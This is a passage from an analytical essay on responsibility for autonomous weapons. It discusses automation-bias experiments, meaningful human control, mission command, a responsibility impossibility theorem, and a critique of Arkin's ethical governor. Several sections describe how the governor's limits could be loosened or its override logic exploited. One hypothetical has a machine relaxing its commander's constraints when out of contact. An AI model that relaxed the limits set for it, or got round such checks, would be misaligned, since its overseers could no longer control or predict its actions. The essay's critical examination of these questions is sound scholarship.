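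Convicting them would be harder than blaming them. A commander who approves thousands of such attacks can be practically certain that some will be aimed at civilians, but he can say of any one attack that the target was 90% likely to be a militant. Article 30 requires proof of what he knew would happen, and a charge usually concerns a particular attack. Knowing the error rate can't be enough by itself either, since every artillery commander knows that some of his shells will go astray. His moral blame depends on whether he could reasonably have reduced the error rate, and here he could have, by giving his officers longer to check each target.

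### How people defer and whom they blame

Experiments suggest that people would be poor at catching a machine's mistakes even with more time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern is worrying for armies, which tend to give operators a short course before deploying them. The study can't show that such a course would make soldiers more prone to automation bias, however, because it tested members of the public and measured how much they knew about AI rather than teaching them.

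Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), simulated drone strikes. Participants briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot gave them advice, which was in fact random. When the advice contradicted their judgment, participants changed their minds in most cases (about two-thirds in the larger of the two experiments). Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

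Their deference was understandable, since they had only a faint memory of a picture and no reason to think that the robot was guessing. But the result shows how little protection a human check can give. Suppose a machine wrongly labels ten civilians as enemies, and the operator's first impression is correct for seven of them. If he gives in to the machine two-thirds of the time, he saves only two or three. An army that advertised his presence as a safeguard would considerably overstate the protection he provides. If a court convicted him for the other seven or eight deaths, it would be making him a crumple zone for the machine's errors.

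Elish's theory predicts that the public would blame him too. But in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about a weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they blamed the humans less when an autonomous system was involved. This result may be compatible with Elish's theory, because the machine plainly makes the decision in Sparrow's story, whereas news reports about a real accident often begin with a person who pressed something or failed to. If so, blame could depend a good deal on who tells the story first, and in war that is usually the army that owns the weapon.

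## What counts as meaningful human control

A person approved the launch that killed the crew of the British Tornado, and if +972's sources were telling the truth, a person approved each of Lavender's targets too. Neither had the kind of control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible for a death. Many campaigners and governments therefore ask for meaningful human control, meaning the degree and kind of control over force that law or morality requires, but they still have to work out what that degree and kind are.

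### Where the phrase came from

UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. Diplomats soon took up the idea. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* reports that at an early international meeting Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring human control over individual attacks.

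Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, trace the phrase to two premises. The first is that it's unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that he should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", doesn't control the weapon in any substantive sense. The second premise matters more. If a man presses the button whenever a light turns green, an engineer could replace him with a switch triggered by the same light. The same people would die, and the only difference would be that the record no longer had his name in it.

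According to Article 36's summary of the paper, meaningful control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; a user with accurate information about the weapon and the place of use; the chance to act in time; and some standard of accountability. Most of these conditions depend on what people do long before or after anyone fires the weapon.

Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) calls for meaningful human control over "every individual attack". How strict this requirement is depends on how much counts as one attack. Dropping one bomb on one bridge is clearly a single attack. But if a general could count a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a single approval would be enough for all of them.

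### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops a philosophical theory of meaningful human control, starting from what the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control. Suppose a learner driver turns left in a car with dual controls, and her instructor would have forced the car left if she hadn't. She couldn't have made the car go anywhere else, but she still steered it and is responsible for the turn. According to Fischer and Ravizza, this is because the turn came from her own way of making decisions, which responds to reasons. If that's right, someone can control an outcome without being able to prevent it, and the usual requirement that they could have acted otherwise is too strict.

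Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to people and machines together, with two conditions. The first is tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. Baum and colleagues say that a system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. A weapon that fires at a building, but would not have fired if the building were a hospital, tracks the reason to spare hospitals. Longo points out that the system must both represent the world accurately and respond to people's values and changing instructions. A weapon could fail by mistaking a hospital for a barracks, or by identifying the hospital correctly and bombing it because nobody had programmed it to spare hospitals.

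The condition doesn't specify whose reasons count, or which ones. Baum and colleagues describe a later refinement that separates reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car might brake and merge flawlessly but drive much too fast for an owner who wants above all to get home safely. A weapon might hit the truck it was meant to destroy, but on a bridge that the commander was trying to keep open for refugees.

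The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and what is morally at stake, and must be in a suitable position to bear responsibility for it. Hawley understood the danger of the Patriot's automatic mode long before the deaths in Iraq, but he couldn't change how the army used it, so his understanding didn't put the Patriot under meaningful human control. If an engineer knows how the weapon fails and a commander knows the town, the condition can be met only if one of them learns what the other knows.

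### Three test cases

Meaningful human control requires that the weapon respond to a person's decision and that the decision respond to the morally relevant facts. An officer who approves each target in a few seconds meets the first condition, because he can say no, but he hardly has time to meet the second. If the man on his screen were a baker who had bought a militant's old phone, rather than the militant himself, the officer would probably see the same file and still approve the target.

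An army cannot show that its officers exercise meaningful control just by showing that they reject some targets. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and an officer who is mostly guessing rejects 10% of the wrong proposals and 10% of the right ones. He rejects 100 proposals, but 90 of the 900 people he approves are still there by mistake, the same 10% as before. To show that he has any control, the army would have to show that he rejects wrong proposals at a higher rate than right ones.

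Tracing might succeed here even though tracking fails. If a general knew the error rate and what a few seconds of review would miss, he understood the moral stakes and can answer for the deaths. The attacks still weren't under meaningful human control, because the baker would have died whatever reasons anyone had to spare him.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to attack tanks on four kilometres of road for the next two hours, then loses contact because the enemy jams her radio. Nobody approves the individual attacks, yet she may have more control than the hurried officer. She studied the road and chose that stretch because only an armoured column was using it, and she would have chosen a different one if there had been a village. Baum and colleagues defend this kind of control as a way to make a system track distant reasons, meaning the plans and values that a person can't keep restating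 while the system works.

Her control weakens as time passes. If a truce begins in the second hour, she has a new reason to stop the attack but no way to do it. A gunner can't recall a shell either, but it lands within a minute or two, and few truces begin in that time. She can set the weapon to refer uncertain cases to her, but that won't work once the radio fails, so she also has to decide in advance what it does without a signal. If it breaks off, she loses the mission to jamming, but if it carries on, it may kill people she would have spared. If the Zaporizhzhia drones really had no antennas, the people who sent them had made that decision before take-off.

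Finally, suppose the weapon operates within every limit but encounters a situation nobody anticipated. A farmer finds an abandoned tank on the road and tows it home behind his tractor, with his son sitting on the turret. The weapon detects a moving tank within the permitted area and time, and destroys it.

Tracking fails because the boy's presence is an excellent reason not to fire, and the weapon would have fired whether he was there or not. But if tracking meant responding to every reason that could matter, no weapon or soldier would pass the test. Fischer and Ravizza don't demand perfect responsiveness from people. Tracking is therefore better understood as a matter of degree, and an army can't determine from the condition alone what degree is enough.

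Tracing depends on what the commander knew. She couldn't have foreseen this farmer, but if she knew that the weapon recognised tanks regardless of who was on them, she knew it would attack anything tank-shaped. That is a much more specific warning than knowing that mistakes happen. If the manufacturer had assured her that the weapon could recognise civilians on a vehicle, and she had no reason to doubt it, the responsibility traces to the manufacturer instead.

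Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, try to turn meaningful human control into a number. They score a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state using it understands it (weighted 0.25), can predict it (0.25), can override it (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit it afterwards (0.10). To pass, the weapon must score at least 0.7*p* + 0.28, where *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. A weapon that nobody can stop but is otherwise perfect scores 0.70, so it passes even when *p* is as high as 0.6. Nayak and colleagues say that each component must also meet its own minimum, and this weapon would fail the one for overriding. This second check is much more sensible than the total score, because excellent records don't make up for having no way to stop an attack.

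### Control spread over many people

Merel Ekelhof argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that discussions of human control should consider the whole process by which a military chooses targets. In Nayak and colleagues' summary of her point, control is spread across a targeting cycle rather than resting with whoever fires the weapon. Before a planned air strike, analysts identify a building, lawyers review it, specialists choose the bomb and estimate how many civilians it might kill, and a commander approves the attack. The pilot may then release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without seeing the building. If control required the pilot to see the target, many ordinary air strikes would count as uncontrolled.

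Pressing a button seems neither necessary nor sufficient for human control over an attack. When many people share control, each can assume that someone else has done the checking. The analysts may expect the pilot to notice a school bus outside the target building, while the pilot expects the analysts to have ruled it out. An autonomous weapon makes this worse if it takes over both identifying the target and the final check before the strike, because an army can remove two human checks while believing it has removed one. Before using such a weapon, the army should be able to name the person who now does each job.

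In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of increasingly automated air-defence systems have lowered the standard of control that militaries accept in practice. As computers took over detecting, tracking and prioritising targets, operators were left supervising machines whose assessments they often didn't have time to question. States had come to regard this as normal before diplomats began to debate a higher standard.

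The Patriot crews fit this description well. It's less clear that human control was better before weapons were computerized. In July 1943, American gunners off Sicily shot down 23 of the 144 American transport planes bringing paratroopers to the island. Bode and Watts's warning is most convincing about the future, when a military used to giving a sailor only a few seconds to veto a launch may come to accept the same arrangement where speed isn't necessary.

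### Command instead of control

Some military researchers want to drop the word "control" altogether. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note that the UN's expert group has already moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (American policy speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment"). They would go further and use "meaningful human command", a phrase from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who proposed directives modelled on patients' advance directives, which tell doctors what they may do.

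Hepworth and colleagues base their own version of meaningful human control on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander tells her subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, and they work out how. In their version, a machine could be the subordinate, and could split up its task and delegate parts to other machines. The human would no longer need to watch it or be able to intervene at every moment, which suits a battlefield where the enemy jams radios and the faster side has the advantage. They intend this approach for all military AI, including autonomous weapons.

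They define control narrowly, as direct oversight with the capacity to intervene, and their criticism applies only to that version. The tracking and tracing conditions don't require a permanent radio link. The commander who chose her stretch of road carefully and then lost contact may satisfy both for a while, and we can describe this without a new term.

The story they use to illustrate their proposal shows the real difference. A commander puts an unconscious soldier into a driverless vehicle and sends it to a field hospital by a partly hidden route. The vehicle must notify her, with a recommendation, if leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle messages her, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. By the time she hears, the vehicle is partway round, and she replies that she approves.

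For an ambulance this is probably the right decision. On an hour's drive, the limit allows three minutes and the detour takes just over four. Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as relaxing its constraints to serve the purpose of the mission. But suppose an armed drone has orders to destroy rocket launchers and not to fire within 500 metres of a village. It finds a launcher 400 metres from the village and can't reach its commander. If it relaxed its constraints in the same way, the limit would protect the villagers only while the drone could contact its commander.

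They could reply that they also require legal and ethical guardrails, and that the distance from a village would be one. That's a good reply, but it requires the commander to say beforehand which of her limits the machine may exceed, and the commander in the story never does.

A more general objection is that the proposal leaves the commander responsible but takes away her means of exercising that responsibility. Longo warns that people who supervise drone swarms may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or object. In ordinary mission command, a lieutenant who goes beyond his orders carries part of the blame. If a machine takes his place, his part would presumably pass to the commander. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't return a commander's trust and that its behavior may not always be predictable. The commander could still have ordered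 the ambulance back when she heard about the detour, but she couldn't recall a missile after it had landed.

The objection isn't decisive against every form of command. Generals have always had to answer for units they couldn't reach. It is fair to hold a commander responsible for a machine out of contact if she set limits it can't exceed and knew roughly what it would do within them. It is much less fair if the machine can rewrite her limits and she has to approve the result afterwards. (If she knew it could and sent it anyway, she is to blame for that.)

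### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, nobody can assign responsibility properly at all. They think a proper assignment must meet four conditions:

- Attributability: only members whose actions affect an outcome get a share of the responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: no member's share is larger than the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
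- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

One measure of a machine's autonomy is the product of two fractions: the share of its actions that its supervisor wouldn't approve, and the share of its beliefs that the supervisor can't infer from his own. An accompanying theorem applies to feedback loops that include both people and machines. For example, a scout drone might guide an attack drone, the results of the attack might change what the operator does, and the operator's actions might then change what the scout drone looks for.

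Let *L* be the autonomy of the least autonomous machine in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that everyone in the loop has to predict machines whose workings they can't fully observe, so nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *L*. By the foreseeability condition, nobody's share of the responsibility can be larger than that. With *n* members, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *L*). They must add up to 1, which is impossible if *L* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. For the operator and his two drones, the threshold is about 0.67. If *L* is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves at least a tenth of it unassigned.

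The proof also needs several technical assumptions:

- Each machine's behaviour is a mixture of what its humans want and what it would do by itself. This is tolerable as an approximation, and Tibebu and Shemtaga show that small departures from it move the threshold only slightly.
- Members can foresee an outcome if and only if they affect it. This is false of armies. A staff officer watching a video feed without a radio can foresee a strike he can't stop, and an officer whose superiors hid the test results can cause one he couldn't foresee.
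- The feedback settles into a stable pattern, and who influences whom stays fixed. In combat the enemy is trying to prevent the first, and deaths and broken radio links prevent the second.

If these assumptions fail, we can't conclude anything about the unit from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't apply to drones that never hear from their operators, because there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that one-way arrangements are governable however autonomous the machine is. On their view, a drone without an antenna is governable, while a team whose operator keeps correcting his drones may not be. That is an odd result if correcting a weapon is part of controlling it.

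The commander is the biggest problem in applying the proof to a military unit. The proof applies only if nobody outside the loop affects the outcome, but a commander outside it may have decided where the drones would fly and whether they would fly at all. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that an outsider's action doesn't change the equations that describe how the members behave. That may be true, but the commander's order can be an input to those equations, and a different order would lead to a different outcome. If she counts as affecting the outcome, she could bear the missing tenth of the responsibility.

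The foreseeability condition is also wrong, as a case without AI shows. A guard loads one chamber of a revolver, spins it, points it at a prisoner and pulls the trigger. The prisoner dies. The guard could foresee the death with a probability of only one in six, so the condition gives him at most a sixth of the responsibility, and nobody else is there to bear the rest. Yet everyone would say he is fully responsible. A person can be fully responsible for a death he knew was merely possible. Likewise, an officer who sends out a team of drones knowing there is a one in six chance they will attack a clinic can be fully responsible if they do.

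Completeness is doubtful too, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided among people. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible. In Simpson and Müller's example of a once-in-300-years flood, no one is to blame.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they note that this checks only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real groups. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it's enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The law already treats states in much this way.

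Their practical advice holds despite these objections. They suggest designing systems whose machines don't adapt to the human reviewer's reactions while a decision is under way, because people may foresee less than they think when they and the machines keep adjusting to one another. Whoever pairs an operator with drones can make that design choice before the drones take off.

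## Building the laws of war into the weapon

A commander who loses contact with an autonomous weapon depends on whatever limits people built into it beforehand. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to turn the laws of war into such limits. He proposed the project to the US Army in 2006 and carried it out with army funding. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)* describes the goal as "an artificial conscience" for a robot.

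By 2009 Arkin's team had built three software prototypes. An ethical governor checks every attack the robot is about to make and can block it. A responsibility advisor makes an operator accept responsibility for a mission before it starts. An ethical adaptor takes weapons away from the robot if its attacks do more damage than expected.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor is named after the device James Watt put on his steam engines to stop them running too fast. It sits between the robot's controller, the software that decides what to do next, and its actuators, the parts that carry out the decision, such as a bomb release. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the governor as a function. If the controller's proposed response *ρ* is in the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor maps it to ø, the null response, or to an acceptable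 alternative. Every other response goes through unchanged.

The governor's rules, which Arkin's team calls constraints, either forbid an attack (prohibitions) or require one (obligations). The robot may kill only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that permission alone is not enough, partly because an explicit obligation makes it easier to trace an attack to a person. For example, the law may allow the robot to kill an enemy soldier it finds asleep in a barn, but the robot won't do so unless someone has ordered attacks on targets of that kind.

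For each proposed attack, the software works through these steps:

1. It confirms that someone has authorised lethal force, that the attack is militarily necessary and that a person has assumed responsibility.
2. It compares *λ*, its certainty about what the target is, with *τ*, a threshold that someone set before the mission.
3. It checks every active prohibition. If even one applies, the robot doesn't fire.
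4. It checks the active obligations. At least one must apply.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target without too much harm to civilians. If it finds none, the robot doesn't fire.

If a prohibition blocks the attack because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the software signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. This would have saved the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example, if the aircraft's sensors could detect their surrender.

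Setting the numerical threshold in the second step is a moral choice. The First Additional Protocol requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt. If an officer sets the threshold at 0.95, and the certainty figures are accurate, a target that only just passes has a one in twenty chance of having been misidentified. When a target falls below the threshold, the robot can move closer for a better look without risking a soldier's life.

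### What a rule looks like

Each constraint is a small record. The one that protects cultural property looks roughly like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

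The descriptions are for people to read. The governor uses the logical form, and blocks the attack if both of its conditions are true: the robot has identified the target, and the target is near a cultural landmark.

The full description forbids attacking a museum, while the logical form forbids attacking a tank parked beside one, which the law sometimes allows. This mistake, if it is one, makes the robot more cautious, but a programmer could as easily make one that leaves it less cautious. The programmer also has to decide how many metres count as "near". Arkin and his colleagues recognise that the people who translate rules into code take on great responsibility.

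The governor stores its constraints in two memories. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which apply on every mission and can be changed only with "two-key" permission, which requires two people. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for one mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys or a ban on firing outside a certain area.

The "activity" field is a flag that switches a constraint on or off. Officers can use it to choose which rules of engagement apply on a given day, and it also records an operator's decision to override a rule. The governor ignores any constraint whose flag is off, so a correctly worded ban on bombing hospitals could remain in the robot's memory and have no effect.

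### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The drone patrolled two zones where it was allowed to attack. The team set the controller to fire at every enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop it from firing.

In one demonstration, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The team based this on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone has authority to attack and has identified the soldiers with enough certainty, so the first two steps succeed. The software then records that the soldiers are inside the permitted zone and near a cultural landmark (the cemetery), which meets both conditions of the cultural property rule. The governor blocks the attack at this third step, without checking obligations or weapons,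 and reports which rule was responsible.

In another, an enemy convoy is driving between a hospital, a full apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out the attack as such, and there is an obligation to attack enemy convoys, so the software goes on to search for a way of doing it. It uses figures that the team invented:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
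|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot | 0.5 feet |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet | 10 feet |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet | 500 feet |

The search begins with the most effective weapon. It tries each position from which the drone could release it, discards those that would break a prohibition, for example by damaging the hospital, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. It then checks whether that harm is acceptable given the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. The search moves on to a less effective weapon only if the harm is too great. In the demonstration, it chose a GBU-12 and a position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

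So the governor stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable instead of looking for the least harmful attack overall. It never compares the bomb with the Hellfires, which would probably have left the taxi unharmed. If each missile had an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, firing all four would have succeeded about 59% of the time. A commander might still prefer the bomb. But Arkin's team says it follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers to actively try to reduce civilian deaths, and someone who took that seriously would at least compare the two options.

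### Accepting responsibility

The responsibility advisor is Arkin's answer to Sparrow, and to Matthias's argument from 2004 that nobody can fairly answer for a machine that learns. An operator goes through five steps before a mission:

1. He enters his name, his military ID number and the date of his last training, and the system checks whether he is authorised.
2. He picks a mission from a list that a superior has approved.
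3. He reads the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and ticks a box for each.
4. He does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since his training.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission.

This removes some excuses, since an operator who has ticked a box about hospitals can't claim that nobody told him about them. The governor also partly answers Matthias's argument, because its rules don't change during a mission, and before the mission the operator can read any changes the software has made to them.

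But a weapon is most likely to surprise its operator by misidentifying a target, and he can complete all five steps without learning how often that happens. Like the general who signs Champagne and Tonkens's blank check, he agrees to take the blame without knowing how the machine is likely to fail. People also tick boxes without reading the text next to them.

The advisor also handles overrides. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason, but making the robot fire against the governor's ruling takes two. Arkin and colleagues take from Walzer the idea that leaders may break the laws of war only when catastrophe is imminent, and must then bear the guilt. They don't want a robot to make that decision. The person who wants it to fire must read and acknowledge each rule he is breaking, and a second person, ideally his immediate superior, must also authorise the attack. The robot then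 counts as an extension of the soldier, and the operators take full responsibility. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that a message would also go to military lawyers, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He and his colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that permits firing.

The design combines these two powers with an exclusive-or, which is a flaw because an override then reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack on a truck, and the operator overrides it because he sees children by the road. A moment later the truck passes a mosque, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, it reverses that decision too, and the weapon can fire. The two-key rule ought to prevent this, but only if a programmer has foreseen that an override meant to stop an attack can later permit one. Two separate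 switches, one for each power, would be safer.

The team had built only part of the advisor by 2009, and its test was small. An experimenter posing as an inexperienced user prepared two missions, the cemetery and one resembling a video in which an Apache helicopter crew fires on three men planting a bomb and is then told to kill the wounded survivor. The advisor displayed the relevant rules both times. The test is evidence that the software can find the right text, but not that operators who read it will behave any better, which Arkin and colleagues were still trying to find out.

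### Simulated guilt

The governor acts before an attack and the ethical adaptor acts afterwards. It keeps a running total, *V*<sub>guilt</sub>, which can only go up during a mission. After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and from reports by people nearby, and compares this with the damage it predicted. If the result is much worse than predicted, the total rises. In the prototype, the amount added is

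*a* × (∞ × *F* + 1 × *C* + 50 × *E* + 25 × *S*)

where *F* is the number of friendly soldiers killed and *C* the number of civilians killed. *E* measures how far the civilian deaths exceeded what the target's importance justified, and *S* does the same for damage to civilian buildings. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. (The full model has further terms for the robot's own guilt threshold and for criticism from its operators.)

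Each class of weapon has its own limit, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. When the total passes a limit, the robot can no longer use that class. At 100 it loses all its weapons and can only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people review what happened, although an operator can override this as well.

In Arkin and colleagues' example, a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that the strike will harm no civilians. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's sensors show a badly damaged building. The total rises by 0.75 × (0 + 2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, and the helicopter can no longer use its bombs. It attacks a second target with Hellfire missiles and kills more civilians. This brings the total to 100, which disarms the helicopter.

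Of those 57.75 points, only 1.5 are for the two deaths, and nearly all the rest are for exceeding what the target justified. If the mission's targets were important enough to justify the civilian deaths, each death would add 0.75 points, and the helicopter could kill 133 civilians before it reached 100. A single dead soldier from its own side would disarm it at once. Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily and say that nobody should use them in the field. But they emphasized unexpected harm deliberately, and for some purposes that's sensible. Unexpected deaths suggest that the robot's predictions are wrong, which is a good reason to stop it using its largest bombs.

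"Guilt" is therefore a misleading name for what the adaptor computes. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey compares the adaptor to a thermostat that turns off the heat at a set temperature, and suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral term. Arkin and colleagues say in a note that the robot doesn't feel guilt as a human might. They argue that having such a mechanism is better than not having one, which is true for a robot that returns to fight again. But the mechanism has no effect on a drone that blows itself up on its first target, as the ones in Zaporizhzhia did.

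### Recognising a civilian

All of this software depends on the robot identifying targets accurately. Arkin's team called this a major assumption of its research, and Arkin and colleagues later wrote that it was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". The governor and the adaptor ran only in simulation, where the team could stipulate that the people in the cemetery were soldiers. If the drone had mistaken civilian mourners in an open field for soldiers, the governor would have found no landmark nearby and allowed the attack.

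Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, calls the governor a "back-end system" because it relies on information from other systems that nobody has built. He thinks robots lack three things that the rule of distinction requires: sensors good enough to separate civilians from fighters and to recognise the wounded and the surrendering, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code (the First Additional Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who isn't a combatant), and the common sense to interpret what they see. His example is the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that searches for radar signals and dives onto the source if it isn't on a list of friendly radars. It can't distinguish an anti-aircraft battery's radar from one on the roof of a school.

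The second of these objections is a form of the third. "Not a combatant" is easy to write in code, but it is hard to decide whether a man digging beside a road at night is planting a bomb or clearing a drain, and a better definition wouldn't settle that. The prototype contained a logic interpreter, which applied the rules correctly to the facts the team gave it, so Sharkey goes too far when he says that the governor has no inference engine. But he is right that it had no means of finding those facts for itself.

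Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly objects that a robot could not understand a person's intentions, which it would need to do to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. Arkin replies in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that saying so doesn't make it true, and that the same reasoning would have ruled out supersonic aircraft and space stations. This is a weak argument, since people have also confidently predicted many inventions that never came.

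He has a better reply. A soldier who sees a man running towards him may have one second to decide whether the man is frightened or attacking, and if he guesses wrong he may die. A robot can wait, because nobody dies if the man turns out to have a grenade. So it doesn't always need to understand his intentions. This works only if the army is willing to lose expensive robots, and it doesn't help when the robot is guarding soldiers who would also be in range of the grenade. But it does show that a machine could kill fewer civilians than a soldier would even if it were worse at reading people. (Arkin goes further and expects robots eventually to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, at least on narrowly limited missions.)

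Some protected places are much easier to recognise than protected people. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* defends Arkin's design with the case of the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, where an American gunship attack killed 42 people in October 2015. Programmers could give a drone the coordinates of every hospital and teach it to recognise a large red cross on a roof. This is probably the governor's best use, because the rule is simple and the facts don't depend on anybody's intentions. But the Americans already had the hospital's coordinates. The gunship had taken off in a hurry without its list of protected sites, so a governor would also have to prevent takeoff until the list was loaded.

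### How much is a target worth?

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce harm to civilians, and he notes that the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". If a school with 200 children is near the target, the software might find a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all if 50 children will die.

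The governor solves a version of the easy problem, after people have settled the hard one. Before the software runs, someone decides that a target is a 4 rather than a 3, and someone else decides how many deaths count as "medium". At level 5, the prototype's table accepts high collateral damage and gives no upper limit. If "high" includes 50 children, the governor will approve the attack on the target beside the school. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical, but any army that used such a table would have to replace them with real ones.

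The table has some merit, since officers already make such decisions and writing them down lets others inspect them. But an officer who judges a particular attack can consider things the table leaves out, such as a likely truce tomorrow, whereas Arkin's scale was fixed before the drone took off.

Arkin doesn't think the rules are easy to code. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he lists the usual difficulties: ethical rules are abstract, their conditions are imprecise, it is often unclear what action they require, and they conflict with one another. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* includes turning international agreements into something a machine can use among the "daunting problems remaining". Yet Arkin told Robohub that his logic didn't have to be deep, because the rules are so explicit in many cases. These views are compatible because some rules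 are more explicit than others. The ban on attacking hospitals is fairly explicit, at least until fighters move into one, but "excessive" in the rule of proportionality isn't explicit at all.

### Who governs the governor?

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, makes a different objection, which would apply even if the robot could recognise every civilian. He argues that the comparison with Watt's governor conceals a conflict of interest. A factory owner doesn't want his steam engine to run too fast and break, so he has no reason to tamper with its governor. An army wants its target dead, but it also designs and operates the ethical governor that is supposed to stop the robot from killing when the rules forbid it. Matthias concludes that this conflict makes effective control impossible.

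The prototype gives an army many ways to loosen its restrictions. If the governor keeps blocking attacks on an enemy leader who lives among civilians, a general can raise the leader's importance rating from 3 to 5, lower the certainty threshold, enlarge the permitted zone or switch off a constraint. The software would not flag any of these changes as a war crime, and most of them would look like ordinary planning to the people making them.

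Arkin's design has some protection against this. The two-key rule stops one angry operator from overriding a prohibition alone, but the second key ideally belongs to his superior, who may want the target dead just as much. Arkin and colleagues also propose reporting each override to "International Authorities" as well as to American lawyers. This is a better safeguard because the recipients don't share the army's interest, though the army would have to agree to send the reports. Neither safeguard covers a general who chose convenient settings at the start and so never needs to override anything.

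Still, "impossible" is too strong. A governor could stop a crew from taking revenge for a dead friend when their army wants them to obey the law, but it can't restrain an army that has decided to break the law. Similarly, a delivery company can fit its vans with speed limiters that only the company can remove, and they work well as long as it wants its drivers to slow down.

Matthias also complains that the governor leaves no room for conscience and dissent. A soldier who sees that an order is wrong can refuse it even if his army's rules permit it. Arkin and colleagues insist that a robot should also reject unlawful orders, but the governor can reject an order only if it violates the governor's constraints. If officers write a bad rule of engagement and translate it accurately into constraints, every robot in the army will follow it.

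### After the governor

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he had handed in his project and got little or no feedback from the Pentagon. Researchers have since taken the idea in several directions. The examples in his chapter for UNODA include these:

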